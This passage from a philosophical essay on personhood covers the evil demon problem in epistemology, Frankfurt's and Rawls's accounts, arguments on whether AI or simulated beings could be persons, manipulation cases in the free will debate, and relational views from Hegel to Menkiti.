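He gave this up two years later, and Graham collects the reasons. It is unclear whose general beliefs should count, and which of them. If people generally believed in wizards, normal worlds would contain wizards. If our general beliefs contradicted one another, no world would fit them all, and perhaps nobody's beliefs would be justified. Cohen also supplied a counterexample, in which beings live in a world with clairvoyance waves that carry information to them as light does to us. Their clairvoyant beliefs are accurate, but the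 theory would make those beliefs unjustified because clairvoyance doesn't work in the worlds we call normal. A native could be in the same position if its makers gave it senses unlike ours.

In 1979 Goldman also suggested counting only how a process performs in environments that nobody manipulates. Graham objects that, on this view, a benevolent God who arranged the world so that our senses worked would deprive us of justified beliefs. Graham adds that people manipulate their surroundings whenever they turn on a light. The suggestion would also count against natives whose makers never lied to them, because the makers designed everything around them.

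In 1988 Goldman proposed two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified only if the process that produced it is reliable where the believer uses it. It is weakly justified if the process is unreliable there but the believer is blameless. On this view, Norma's beliefs can be strongly justified, while Vicki's are only weakly justified.

Laurence BonJour replied that this doesn't capture the intuition that people in the demon world are "at least as justified in their beliefs as we are in ours". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a repair that counts every blameless belief as weakly justified, so that Norma's and Vicki's beliefs share a status. But someone brainwashed by a cult is also blameless, so his beliefs would share it too. Robert Audi insists that Vicki's beliefs have more in their favour than his. Neither blamelessness nor reliability distinguishes her from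 him, but she formed her beliefs by responding to what seemed to be in front of her.

### Reliability in whose world?

Juan Comesaña tried to do without separate kinds of justification. He proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is actually reliable. "Actually" can refer to different worlds, just as "here" has one meaning but refers to different places when different people use it. Vicki's beliefs are justified if "actually" refers to our world, where her visual process is right 95% of the time, but unjustified if it refers to the world in which she uses the process, where the figure is 0%. The argument against reliabilism would then seem to work only because it switches between these readings.

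Comesaña's proposal relies on Robert Stalnaker's framework for sentences whose content depends on the world in which someone utters them. Comesaña needs one reading of "Vicki's process is actually reliable" to be true and the other false. In *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, Ball and Blome-Tillmann argue that the framework doesn't support his proposal. They show that both readings are true in Stalnaker's framework when we say the sentence in our world. *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* concludes that until someone supplies a better linguistic explanation, indexical reliabilism risks becoming just the claim that there are two concepts of justification.

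Ernest Sosa's similar view, on which an ability counts if it would succeed in the speaker's own world, faces a different problem. Graham points out that the clairvoyant beings would speak truly if they called their beliefs justified, and so would we if we denied it. We would be right to call Vicki's beliefs justified, but she would be wrong to do so, because "actual" refers to the vat world when she says it. Perhaps "justified" can work like that, but it would be strange if the schoolteacher were a rational being when we described her and not when she described herself.

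Michael Bergmann appeals to design instead of the speaker's world. He holds that a belief can be justified if it comes from faculties that are working properly and would reach the truth in the environment that evolution or a maker designed them for. A captive passes this test because her eyes evolved to guide people around real objects. But a deceiver could design a native whose senses were never meant to find the truth in any environment. Bergmann accepts that only some deceived subjects have justified beliefs. If so, two natives could reason equally well from the same experiences, and only the one whose designer had better intentions would have justified beliefs.

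### Excused but not justified

Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn defend a stricter view, on which a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. On this view, none of Vicki's beliefs about the park is justified, but she has an excellent excuse for holding them. In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn discusses a similar case from Bernard Williams, in which someone mistakes petrol for gin, mixes it with tonic and drinks it. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath think the drinker can justify what he did, because it was the sensible thing to do given his evidence. Littlejohn answers that a good excuse, too, requires a sensible response. If the drinker had ignored a strong smell of petrol, he would have had no excuse.

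Critics object that calling Vicki excused groups her with people who have been drugged or brainwashed. Littlejohn replies with a distinction from P. F. Strawson. A justification shows that there was sufficient reason for an act or belief. An excuse shows that there wasn't, but that it would be wrong to blame the agent, who was able to respond to reasons. An exemption applies to someone whose ability to do so is missing or impaired, such as an infant. Vicki is excused because her ability works and she uses it well, while the brainwashed believer is exempt because his ability doesn't work properly.

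The ability's role is even clearer in Williamson's version, which distinguishes three norms that Dykstra discusses in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* The primary norm is to believe only what you know. The secondary norm is to be disposed to follow the primary one, and the tertiary norm is to believe what someone with that disposition would believe in your situation. Vicki constantly breaks the primary norm, but she can satisfy the other two. Williamson argues that satisfying only the tertiary norm excuses a belief without justifying it, and he offers cases of plainly unjustified beliefs that seem to satisfy it. Dykstra replies that Williamson states the norm only roughly, and that these beliefs don't satisfy a more careful version, so they can't show that the norm fails to justify.

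The strict view has another problem. Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is what she knows, so Norma has more evidence than Vicki that she has hands. Nicholas Silins points out that this has an odd consequence if confidence should match evidence. Norma should then be more confident than Vicki that she has hands, even though neither could tell which woman she was.

Kent Bach and Mylan Engel suggest that people are judging two different things, the believer and her belief. The believer is justified, because she thinks as carefully as anyone could, but her belief isn't, because it comes from an unreliable process. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel object that if someone is justified in believing something, it follows logically that her belief is justified. Even if they are right about the word "justified", we can still assess a thinker separately from her beliefs, and personhood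 depends on what the thinker is like.

### The competence that a victim keeps

Philosophers who disagree about whether Vicki's beliefs are justified mostly agree that she is rational. Graham reports that reliabilists who deny that her beliefs are justified usually grant that she is rational to hold them. Littlejohn can excuse her only if her rational capacities are intact. Weatherson, in *Deontology and Descartes' Demon*, calls such victims excellent epistemic agents, meaning that they handle their evidence as well as anyone could, even though they are poor perceivers. So all these views can accept that a deceived subject is competent to respond to reasons. If this competence makes someone a person, the schoolteacher is still a person.

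Weatherson's division between perception and reflection explains why success matters less than competence here. He thinks we should judge perceptual beliefs by their accuracy, because we form them much as simple animals do. But people can also reflect on what they perceive, and we should judge the results by how well reasons support them. The operator has ruined the schoolteacher's perceptual beliefs, which she forms much as the bat does. She can still ask whether the bell was early, and this ability to reflect was supposed to distinguish her from the bat.

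A thinker whose competence never leads to the truth may deserve less praise, but is no less an agent. Weatherson compares a woman who dives into a pond and saves two drowning children with a man who dives into another pond to do the same but finds it empty. The man is just as much an agent as the woman, though Weatherson thinks she deserves more praise. He thinks that a deceived thinker similarly deserves less praise than one who reaches the truth.

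A person also doesn't need to reason as well as Vicki. James Pryor describes three victims of massive deception. One reasons carelessly and could do better, another has learned methods with subtle flaws that nobody could expect him to notice, and the third reasons perfectly. Only the third seems to have justified beliefs, but all three are persons. We can criticise the careless one because he has an ability that he isn't using properly. Natives are especially likely to resemble the badly taught victim, since a deceiver may have chosen everything from which they learned to reason.

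In *Can Deceived Subjects be Rational?*, Lee argues that rationality is itself a competence that a subject exercises. In her example, two detectives, Goodsmith and Badsmith, are searching a forest for a murderer. Each seems to see someone hide behind a tree and concludes that it is the murderer. Somebody is behind Goodsmith's tree, but a demon has produced the whole scene for Badsmith. Lee thinks Badsmith is as rational as Goodsmith, because both exercise the same competence, though Badsmith does so in worse circumstances.

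On the standard view, however, reasons are facts, and there is no fact about a hidden figure for Badsmith to respond to. Some philosophers look for another fact that could be her reason, and the obvious candidate is the fact that someone seems to be behind the tree. Lee finds the existing accounts unsatisfactory and thinks they make rationality depend too much on things outside the subject. But anyone who keeps the standard view can still accept that a deceived subject responds to facts about how things seem to her.

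A more serious difficulty is that Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed at something one aims at, as a skilled archer is disposed to hit the target. If reasoning aims at truth, a native whose reasoning has never reached the truth might seem to have no competence. Reliabilists have a partial answer, which is that a process can be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones. The schoolteacher reasons that every pupil in the room has an essay, that Tom is in the room, and so that Tom has an essay. Both premises are false under the cap, but if they were true, the conclusion would be true as well, whatever a demon made her see.

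The same idea separates Cohen's careful reasoner from his confused neighbour. Given true premises, the careful one would mostly reach true conclusions and the confused one would not. The answer is only partial because it works best for deduction. How reliably a subject can predict the next case from earlier ones depends on how regular the world is, and a subject in a lawless world could make such predictions in the usual way without any success.

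### When the deceiver does the reasoning

So far the operator has left the schoolteacher's reasoning alone. Suppose he now makes her go wrong whenever she adds two and three, as Descartes imagined a god doing. She gets six each time, and he makes her feel that she has worked it out.

He could have got the same answer from her by making an extra finger appear whenever she counted on her fingers. She would then be reasoning well from a false appearance, as Vicki does. But if he puts the answer straight into her mind, she hasn't drawn it from any appearance, and the mistake is hers only in the sense that she has it.

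One wrong sum doesn't stop anyone from being a person. Some people struggle with numbers, and many make the same mistakes about probability all their lives. The schoolteacher might discover the mistake, because she also knows that three and three make six. If two and three made six as well, two would equal three. To keep her believing the false sum, the operator has to block this inference and any other that would expose him, which means damaging more of her reasoning the more competent she is.

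In the extreme case, he supplies every conclusion. She may still feel that she is thinking hard, but nothing she considers a reason affects what she believes next. By Strawson's distinction, she is exempt, whereas Vicki was excused. On the rationality view, this kind of deception can stop her from being a person, though she would remain a moral patient if she could still suffer.

On the rationality view, whether the schoolteacher is still a person may depend on how the operator interferes with her reasoning. Weatherson uses a distinction that Richard Holton and Stephen Shute draw about self-control. A provocation can undermine someone's self-control, leaving her with less than usual, or overwhelm the self-control she has. The operator could likewise destroy the schoolteacher's ability to reason, or leave it intact and override it whenever she tries to use it. If he destroys it, the rationality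 view no longer counts her as a person. If he only overrides it, the answer depends on whether an ability she can never use still counts as rationality.

It would not help if the conclusions he supplied were true. A kinder operator might take over all her reasoning and always insert the right answer. Her beliefs would then come from a perfectly reliable process, so they would be justified according to simple reliabilism. BonJour argues against reliabilism with a similar case, in which a man called Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Through this power he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but BonJour thinks that his belief isn't justified. If persons are beings that respond to reasons, Vicki is a person despite her false conclusions, because she thinks everything through. The kinder operator's victim is not, even though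 she is right about everything, because she does none of her own reasoning.

A victim might not be able to tell that someone was tampering with her reasoning, since a deceiver who can insert a conclusion can presumably also insert the conviction that it's true. Descartes describes this kind of conviction in the Third Meditation, where he considers simple truths directly and can't help declaring that no deceiver could make two and three add up to anything but five. He tried to remove the doubt by proving that God exists and doesn't deceive, but critics have long complained that he had to trust his reasoning to follow the proof. Nobody else has proved that their reasoning can be trusted without relying on it, so if being a person required such a proof, nobody would be a person.

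A deceiver can also make someone distrust sound reasoning without interfering with it. *Epistemological Ambivalence*, by Williamson, describes a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem. Several distinguished colleagues wrongly tell her that the proof contains a subtle fallacy, and she can't quite follow their explanations. She understands how her proof works, but she also has good reason to trust experts. An operator could easily stage this scene with puppets. The mathematician would be weighing reasons whether she stood by her proof or deferred to her colleagues, so the deception would leave her competence intact.

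### Contradictory evidence

Now suppose the operator gives the schoolteacher conflicting evidence without interfering with her reasoning. Every morning she sees rows of pupils in the assembly hall, but the attendance register shows that nobody has come to school. She could suspend judgement about whether the hall is full, adjust her confidence, or believe both sources.

Descartes suspended judgement in the First Meditation. Weatherson argues that people hold some beliefs voluntarily, and that this requires only the ability to become uncertain, not the ability to believe whatever they like. He doubts that anyone can become uncertain about everything at once. People can reject any particular appearance but not all of them, so the schoolteacher will go on believing that at least some of what she has seen this morning was real. Suspending judgement also wouldn't settle whether she should begin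 the assembly. The ancient sceptics thought people could act on appearances without believing them, so she might begin simply because the hall looks full.

Graded beliefs give her more guidance. Suppose she starts out undecided, and thinks that her eyes are right 90% of the time and the register 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the hall is full, the chance of this conflict is 0.9 × 0.2, because her eyes must be right and the register wrong. If it is empty, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8. Her confidence that the hall is full should then be

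0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69.

She can begin the assembly and still be ready to find she was wrong. If she came to think that each source was right only half the time, her confidence would return to 0.5, and she would have reached something like suspended judgement by calculation.

The calculation assumes that her eyes and the register go wrong independently, which is false if one operator controls both. But repeated disagreement between them can lead her to suspect such control. Two independent sources with those error rates would disagree on 26% of mornings. If she starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that somebody is making them disagree every time, then after six disagreements in a row she should think this about 76% likely. A deceiver who regularly makes the two sources conflict therefore risks discovery by any victim who keeps count.

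Believing both sources would be much worse. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If the schoolteacher believes the hall is full, she must accept that either the hall is full or Paris is in Spain. But she also believes the hall is not full, so she must accept that Paris is in Spain. Some logicians reject one of these steps, which would let her believe both sources without having to believe everything else. Even so, she would have as much reason to start the assembly as to go home.

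Most people hold some inconsistent beliefs without noticing, and this doesn't make them too irrational to be persons. Even someone who notices a conflict may reasonably leave it unresolved for years, as the mathematician might. But if the schoolteacher accepted every appearance and never adjusted one belief in light of another, she would be no more able to check her beliefs than the bat is. This would be hard to notice while her evidence was consistent, because she would seldom need to choose between beliefs. The conflicting register would show that she had never had the ability, and on the rationality view she would not have been a person even when the evidence agreed.

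## The view that a person is an agent who can answer for its acts

A being could check its beliefs carefully and still never ask whether it wants the right things. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, denied that such a being would be a person. He thought persons need reason, but only because it lets them become critical of their own wills.

Frankfurt called a desire to do something a first-order desire and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He used "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act, and he called wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, in order to understand them, without wanting the craving to make him take it. That is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. If the schoolteacher feels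 like shouting at a pupil but wants to be moved by her wish to be patient, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt held that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

Frankfurt called an agent a wanton if it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. Animals and very young children are wantons, and a clever adult who spent weeks planning how to get what he wanted could be one too. Frankfurt illustrated the difference with two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain, so he loses a struggle every time he gives in. The other may have the same conflicting desires but takes neither side, so Frankfurt counts only the first as a person.

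This account doesn't require a person's acts to have the effects she sees. Frankfurt considered someone who has lost the freedom to do what he wants without knowing it, and concluded that his will "may remain as free as it was before". The schoolteacher in the cap is in this position. When she forgets her promise and feels ashamed, she regrets being moved by her wish to get home rather than by her wish to keep her word.

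A deceiver might still damage the schoolteacher's will using only sights and sounds. Frankfurt thought that a severe, unresolved conflict among someone's second-order desires destroys him as a person, because it either paralyses his will or leaves it to operate without him. Suppose that whenever the schoolteacher is patient with Tom, another pupil seems to suffer, and whenever she is strict, Tom seems to suffer. After some years she might no longer prefer that one desire move her rather than the other. The deceiver couldn't be sure of this result, since people often side with one of their desires on very poor evidence.

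### The two moral powers

The political philosopher John Rawls based personhood on two abilities, which he called moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and be motivated by them rather than merely act in line with them. The second is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. In *Political Liberalism*, he held that anyone with both powers to a minimum degree counts as "a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice".

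Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, explain why a person needs both a sense of justice and a conception of the good. A sense of justice enables an agent to justify its conduct to others. Others have something to justify to the agent in turn, because its conception of the good gives it ends that they can help or hinder.

They then argue that neither power requires sentience. By sentience they usually mean experience that feels good or bad, but they intend their argument to cover agents with no experience at all. They are writing about AI systems, and they don't think any present system has the two powers, but their argument also applies to natives. Nobody has settled whether a simulated being can have experiences, but if the argument is right, a native could be a person either way.

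Understanding and applying principles of justice seem to require only thinking, but acting from them seems to require the right motive, and it is hard to say what a motive would be in something that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls wanted to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. Such people are a problem because they would defect if the balance of power changed, whatever they felt in the meantime. On this reading, an agent acts from principles of justice if it would keep to them across a wide range of circumstances, including ones where it could gain by breaking them.

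They add that nobody can verify a human being's motives, but researchers could run an artificial agent through many situations and compare its choices. The operator could test the schoolteacher the same way, and would learn more about her sense of justice than her real colleagues could. He could return her to the same Monday repeatedly, changing only her power in the school, and see whether she still treated her pupils fairly.

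There are more objections to the idea that an unfeeling agent could have a good of its own:

- Nothing can go well or badly for an unfeeling agent, any more than it is good for a spreadsheet to show a profit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that many theories of welfare count achievements or satisfied desires as well as feelings. A human artist may care about her work and not at all about her own happiness.
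- A conception of the good normally includes attachments to other people. They reply that an agent can give weight to others' flourishing for its own sake without having warm feelings.
- Achievements would leave an unfeeling agent cold, and something that leaves an agent cold hardly seems to be good for it. They reply that this complaint originally protected people from philosophers who claimed to know better than they did what was good for them. Using it to overrule an agent's own account of its good would defeat its purpose.
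- An artificial agent's values come from its training, so it isn't their author. They reply that children's values come from their upbringing, and that Rawls asked only that people be able to revise them.

The last reply also applies to a native whose makers chose everything it learned from, if it could come to reject what they taught it.

A critic might still say that real understanding requires experience, so an unfeeling agent can only imitate it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this supposedly real understanding "champagne understanding" and ask what it would add to fair cooperation. They imagine unfeeling agents who have worked alongside humans and kept every rule, but the humans refuse them a share of what they helped to produce. Nobody could justify the refusal to the agents in terms they had reason to accept.

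This argument is weaker for an unfeeling lone subject. The agents in the example have a claim because they took part in a shared enterprise, and taking part required only behaviour. A lone subject shares no enterprise with anyone. Rawls didn't make a person's standing depend on contributing, so the lone subject needn't lose hers, but the reason for thinking that behaviour is enough applies less directly to her.

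They also consider an unfeeling system that has both powers. If an upgrade gave it the faint experience of a shrimp, a sentience requirement would turn it from something with the standing of a chair into a full person, which seems out of proportion. But a small change can matter greatly if it supplies the last missing part, as a spark does in an engine. Their appeal to Rawls's political aims is more convincing. He wanted citizens to agree on who counts without first agreeing on a theory of the mind. That gives a state a good reason to treat an unfeeling agent as a person, though it can have that reason without knowing what the agent really is.

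Both powers also take time. Rawls attributed them to people over a complete life, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore require a person to have memory, lasting commitments and stable dispositions. They accept that a program that ran for a few minutes might be sentient, but doubt that it could be a person. They aren't sure that the idea of a momentary person makes sense. A native whose maker resets it every midnight would pass Locke's test within hours of being made. It is less clear that it has a conception of the good that it can revise, because each reset erases any change of mind about how to live.

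### Ward's conditions and the virtual body

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes that an AI system must have agency, theory of mind and self-awareness to be a person. He thinks these conditions may not be sufficient, and finds the evidence on whether current systems meet them inconclusive.

Ward describes agency in two ways that he regards as essentially equivalent. A system is an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals, or to the extent that it adapts its behaviour in many environments to achieve coherent goals. The schoolteacher fits the first description, just as she counts as one of Dennett's intentional systems, but she does not fit the second, because the deception almost always prevents her from achieving her goals. For example, she wants to return Tom's essay, but there is no essay. Ward values robust success because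 it suggests that a system has learned a rich model of what causes what. The schoolteacher has such a model, though it fits only the world that the operator shows her, so it would be odd to deny that she is an agent just because he has left her nothing real to achieve.

Theory of mind is the ability to have beliefs about others' beliefs. Ward also expects persons to use it in language, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker who means something intends to produce a response in her audience and intends them to recognise that intention. When the schoolteacher tells Tom that she is sorry, she has both intentions. She is wrong to think that Tom will recognise anything, but she has the ability that Ward requires.

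Ward divides self-awareness into four abilities: knowing facts about oneself, knowing that those facts apply to oneself, learning about one's own mind by introspection, and stepping back from one's aims and changing them. He illustrates the second with John Perry's example of a man who sees that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar, then realises that it is himself. The operator could similarly show the schoolteacher a television report about a woman kept in a cap for years. She might pity the woman and never suspect that it was her. But she would still have the ability to recognise herself, and the right clue might be enough for her to do so. She could also still reconsider her aims, an ability Ward connects with Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

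Ward leaves open whether a person must have a body and, if so, whether a virtual one is enough. He suggests bodies may matter because they help a being develop a concept of itself. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks animals acquired this concept as a by-product of learning to distinguish sensory changes caused by their own movements from those caused by the outside world. Ward also cites the suggestion that language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, and that adding one might make them more self-aware.

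If this is why bodies matter, a virtual body should be enough. A native infant sees its arm move each time it tries to wave it, while a ball rolls past whether or not the infant tries to do anything. The infant can learn from this difference where its body ends, whether the arm is made of flesh or data. But its efforts must have reliable results. If its makers only ever showed it a film, in which nothing depended on what it tried to do, it would have no virtual body in the relevant sense, even if a pair of hands were always in view.

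Bodies might instead matter because they let others find a person and tell her apart from everyone else. A virtual body does this for the other inhabitants of the same simulation, but people outside would find only a computer, perhaps one running a million natives at once.

### Saving a child who isn't there

Suppose the operator stages a fire at the school. The schoolteacher, a captive since she was forty, has led her class outside when she sees Tom at an upstairs window. She knows the stairs may collapse, but she goes back in and carries him out. Tom is a puppet, and her real body has been lying in bed the whole time.

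She intended to bring a child out of a burning building and accepted that she might die. She had learned what children and fires are from real ones. A person can intend to rescue someone who turns out not to exist, as a lifeboat crew does when it answers a hoax call.

The schoolteacher decided to go back, and she tried, though she didn't climb any stairs or save anyone. Her life was never in danger either, unless the operator would have killed her when the stairs fell. William James described a patient who had no feeling in his arm. A doctor asked him to shut his eyes and lift the arm, but held it down. When the patient opened his eyes, he was astonished to find that it hadn't moved. He had tried to move it, and as far as he could tell he had succeeded. Some philosophers think every act is fundamentally a trying of this sort, and others think an act requires a bodily movement. On either view,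 the schoolteacher made the decision to go back, and it didn't merely happen to her.

Nobody can praise her for saving a life, but people can praise her courage and her willingness to put a child's safety before her own, because she showed both. By Weatherson's reasoning about the empty pond, she deserves somewhat less praise than a successful rescuer. She could also answer for what she did. If someone asked why she went back, she could say that Tom was at the window and that she was responsible for him.

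Blame works similarly. If she had lit the fire herself to kill Tom, she would have killed nobody, but she would have attempted murder. Since 1981, English courts have been able to convict people of attempting crimes that the facts made impossible.

A rescue among natives could be a complete success. If Tom were a native with a mind of his own, and the fire would have killed him, a native who carried him out would have saved someone. The act would have effects only inside the simulation, but Tom's whole life is there.

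Deception can also hide an act's real effects. Suppose the operator connects the school bell in the false world to a bomb in the real one, so that the bomb explodes when the schoolteacher rings the bell. She is answerable for ending the lesson early, because she knew she was doing that, but she has a complete excuse for the explosion. Dennett's use of Anscombe's point applies here, because she was not aware of her act under the description "setting off a bomb". A deceiver can ensure that she is never to blame for anything that happens in the real world, but she is still answerable for what she thought she was doing.

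### When the deceiver controls her choices

The operator may have staged the fire because he knew she would go back. If so, he controlled her choice in one sense, but by giving her a reason and letting her respond. Iago does something similar when he arranges for Othello to learn that Cassio has Desdemona's handkerchief. Few people in the audience think Iago alone is to blame for Desdemona's death.

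Philosophers disagree more about interference with the choice itself. Derk Pereboom devised the best-known examples, in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain at will. Just before he considers whether to kill White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and this makes his decision inevitable.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly and would decide to kill White in these circumstances.
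3. Plum's family and community trained him so rigorously that he came to reason in this way, with the same result.
4. Plum grew up normally in a world in which earlier causes determine everything that happens, including his decision.

In each case, Plum acts on a desire that he wants to act on, as Frankfurt requires, and he can respond to reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the last case either. If he is right, compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, is false.

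Alfred Mele's zygote example resembles Pereboom's second case, with a goddess in place of the scientists. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, so she can work out how to assemble a fertilised egg that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie deliberates sensibly and controls himself well, and nobody interferes with him again. If he still isn't responsible, it is hard to see how anyone could be responsible in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

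Some compatibilists accept that manipulation and ordinary causes are alike, and conclude that Plum is responsible even in the first case. Michael McKenna defended this answer in *A Hard-Line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008), arguing that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility when he has grown up normally. If the cases really are alike, he argued, the same doubt applies when neuroscientists manipulate Plum.

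Others give a soft-line reply, which looks for a difference that matters. Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, distinguishes two versions. On the first, manipulation removes responsibility when it bypasses the agent's ability to control her own mental life. On the second, the presence of a manipulator matters instead. In the staged fire, the schoolteacher saw Tom and decided for herself, so the operator did not bypass that ability and she is responsible on the first version. On the second, she may not be, because somebody else was steering her.

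In the original version of Pereboom's first case, the neuroscientists produce Plum's every state from moment to moment. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, argued that this case is ambiguous. If the scientists supply each state, Plum's agency seems to play no part, and a compatibilist can readily deny that he is responsible. If his agency plays its normal part, the case is much closer to ordinary causation than it looked. Pereboom later revised the case so that the scientists intervene with a single push of a button. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, thinks this change was unnecessary and considerably weakened Pereboom's argument.

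### What living in a simulation might show

Wen sides with the compatibilists who accept that manipulation and responsibility can go together, and argues for this from the simulation hypothesis, according to which we have always lived in an artificially designed computer simulation:

1. If we are in a simulation, we are manipulated.
2. Even if we are in a simulation, we are morally responsible.
3. We are in a simulation.
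4. So manipulation is compatible with moral responsibility.

Wen assumes the third premise for the sake of argument and supports the first by arguing that simulation and manipulation have the same structure. In both, someone else sets up an initial state, and fixed rules lead from it to an inevitable result through the inhabitant's own workings. One could object that the maker of a simulated world usually wants to see how a whole society develops, not to bring about a particular killing by a particular man. Wen replies that this difference shouldn't matter to people who already see no relevant difference between Pereboom's cases. But Mele's goddess made Ernie for the sake of one particular event, so in this respect she is more like the neuroscientists than like someone who starts a simulation of the Second World War to see who wins.

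Wen gives two reasons for the second premise. One is that the makers would want inhabitants to be responsible, because responsibility gives life meaning and so motivates people. Even a malicious maker would want this, since simulations are expensive and unmotivated inhabitants would waste them. For example, a scientist will work harder to cure cancer if the achievement is really hers. But she would work just as hard if she only believed it was. The makers therefore have a reason to make inhabitants feel responsible, which they could do even if no one was.

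The other reason is better. Wen points out that a simulation can contain agents, actions and a society whose members resent and appreciate one another, responses that Strawson thought central to responsibility. If these are signs of responsibility in a physical world, they should be signs of it in a simulated one. Wen calls them strong indicators, not a guarantee, so someone who thinks that responsibility also requires the absence of a manipulator can still reject the conclusion. A lone subject, who has no society, also lacks these indicators. So the argument shows at most that natives who live in a society can be responsible in a world that someone else designed. It doesn't show that responsibility survives every kind of manipulation, and Wen allows that it may not survive some kinds.

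### Excused, or no longer a person

Even if Pereboom is right that Plum isn't responsible for killing White, it doesn't follow that Plum isn't a person. Pereboom thinks that none of us is responsible in the sense of deserving praise or blame, but he doesn't conclude that there are no persons. He would have to conclude this if being a person required responsibility in that sense.

Frankfurt's addicts also suggest that a person need not be responsible for everything he does. According to *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (Sripada, 2017), both addicts lack control over what they do, and Frankfurt held that the unwilling one is not morally responsible for taking the drug. Yet the unwilling addict is Frankfurt's example of a person. He has lost control of one kind of act, but he still cares which desire moves him.

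So a single manipulated choice at most gives Plum an excuse. He can learn what the neuroscientists did, be horrified by it and try to protect himself in future. Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that direct manipulation prevents the killing from being an exercise of Plum's agency at all, because its causes run through somebody else's activity in the wrong way. If so, Plum needs no excuse, just as a man needs none if someone else lifts his arm and hits a bystander with it. But he would still be an agent in the rest of his life.

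Manipulation that never stops is a different case, which Frankfurt discussed in the later *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), where a devil or a neurologist takes over somebody's mind. If the manipulator supplies each of the victim's states separately, Frankfurt thought the victim is not a person, because nothing in his life develops from anything else in it. But if the manipulator gives him a stable character and then leaves him to respond to events, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that he could be responsible for what he does.

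This distinction is convincing even if Frankfurt was wrong about responsibility. Suppose a maker gives a native a brave character and then leaves it alone. The native can decide to run into a burning school, and can later ask whether it should have stayed with the other children. If the maker instead inserted the decision, the later doubt and the answer to that doubt, the native would have no will of its own to examine, so on the responsible-agency view it would not be a person, even if it looked brave.

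## The view that relations to others make a person

On Frankfurt's view, we can tell whether someone is a person by examining her desires alone. Philosophers in several other traditions think this leaves out the people who shaped those desires and the people she lives among. When the schoolteacher is ashamed of forgetting her promise, she sees herself as a disappointed pupil would see her. If she is a captive, she learned to see herself this way from people she really had disappointed.

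The idea that persons need other persons can mean different things:

- Nobody can become a person without others (the upbringing claim).
- Nobody can remain a person without others (the company claim).
- Being a person consists in others treating one as a person (the status claim).

One can accept any of these claims and reject the rest. People need others to learn a language but can still speak it alone afterward, whereas a banknote is money only while people accept it.

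### Becoming a person

Hegel gave the classic argument in *The Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). A creature that merely wants things finds only objects to eat or push aside, and none of them shows it that it is a self. It can discover this only through another self that can accept or reject it. Hegel called this acceptance recognition, and thought it had to be mutual. In his story, two such creatures fight, and the winner makes the loser his slave. The slave bows to him, but because the master regards the slave as a tool, the bowing can't give him the recognition he fought for.

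Axel Honneth, a German philosopher, turned this into a theory of how people develop. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), he distinguished three kinds of recognition: love, legal respect and social esteem. Children whose carers love them learn to trust their own needs and feelings. People who have the same rights as everyone else learn to see themselves as entitled to make claims. People whose work others value come to value their own abilities. But someone who has had little love or esteem is still a person, so the theory supports the upbringing claim only where recognition is almost entirely missing.

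In 1984 the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that a newborn is not yet a person. He drew on African traditions that he summed up in the saying "I am because we are". In his view, a human being becomes a person gradually, by taking part in the life of the community and carrying out the duties of each role they come to hold, and may fail to become one. He pointed out that in many African societies people bury an infant with little ceremony but mourn an elder at length.

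Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, thought that Menkiti had exaggerated. Akan speakers do say that a cruel man is not a person, but they mean that he falls short of what a person should be, and they don't take away his rights. Gyekye also argued that somebody must already be there to acquire personhood. A child can learn to keep promises only if it can reason and choose, at least a little. On his more moderate view, a community develops these capacities but does not create them.

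The history of deaf children in Nicaragua fits Gyekye's view better than Menkiti's. Until the late 1970s, most of them grew up in hearing families with no sign language and got by with gestures invented at home. When new schools in Managua brought them together, they built a full language within a few years, which none of them had done alone. But they could already make plans and take offence when they arrived, so it would be absurd to say the schools turned them into persons. These children did have families, though, so we can learn little from their history about a child who has nobody.

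### A community inside a machine

Raising a child in isolation to test this view would be unethical, but Lem (1971) imagined a scientist who did something similar with artificial beings. "Non Serviam", in *Vacío perfecto* (*A Perfect Vacuum* in English), is a review of an invented book by an invented Professor Dobb, who breeds intelligent "personoids" in a computer. They live in a world made of mathematics instead of matter and don't know that anyone made them.

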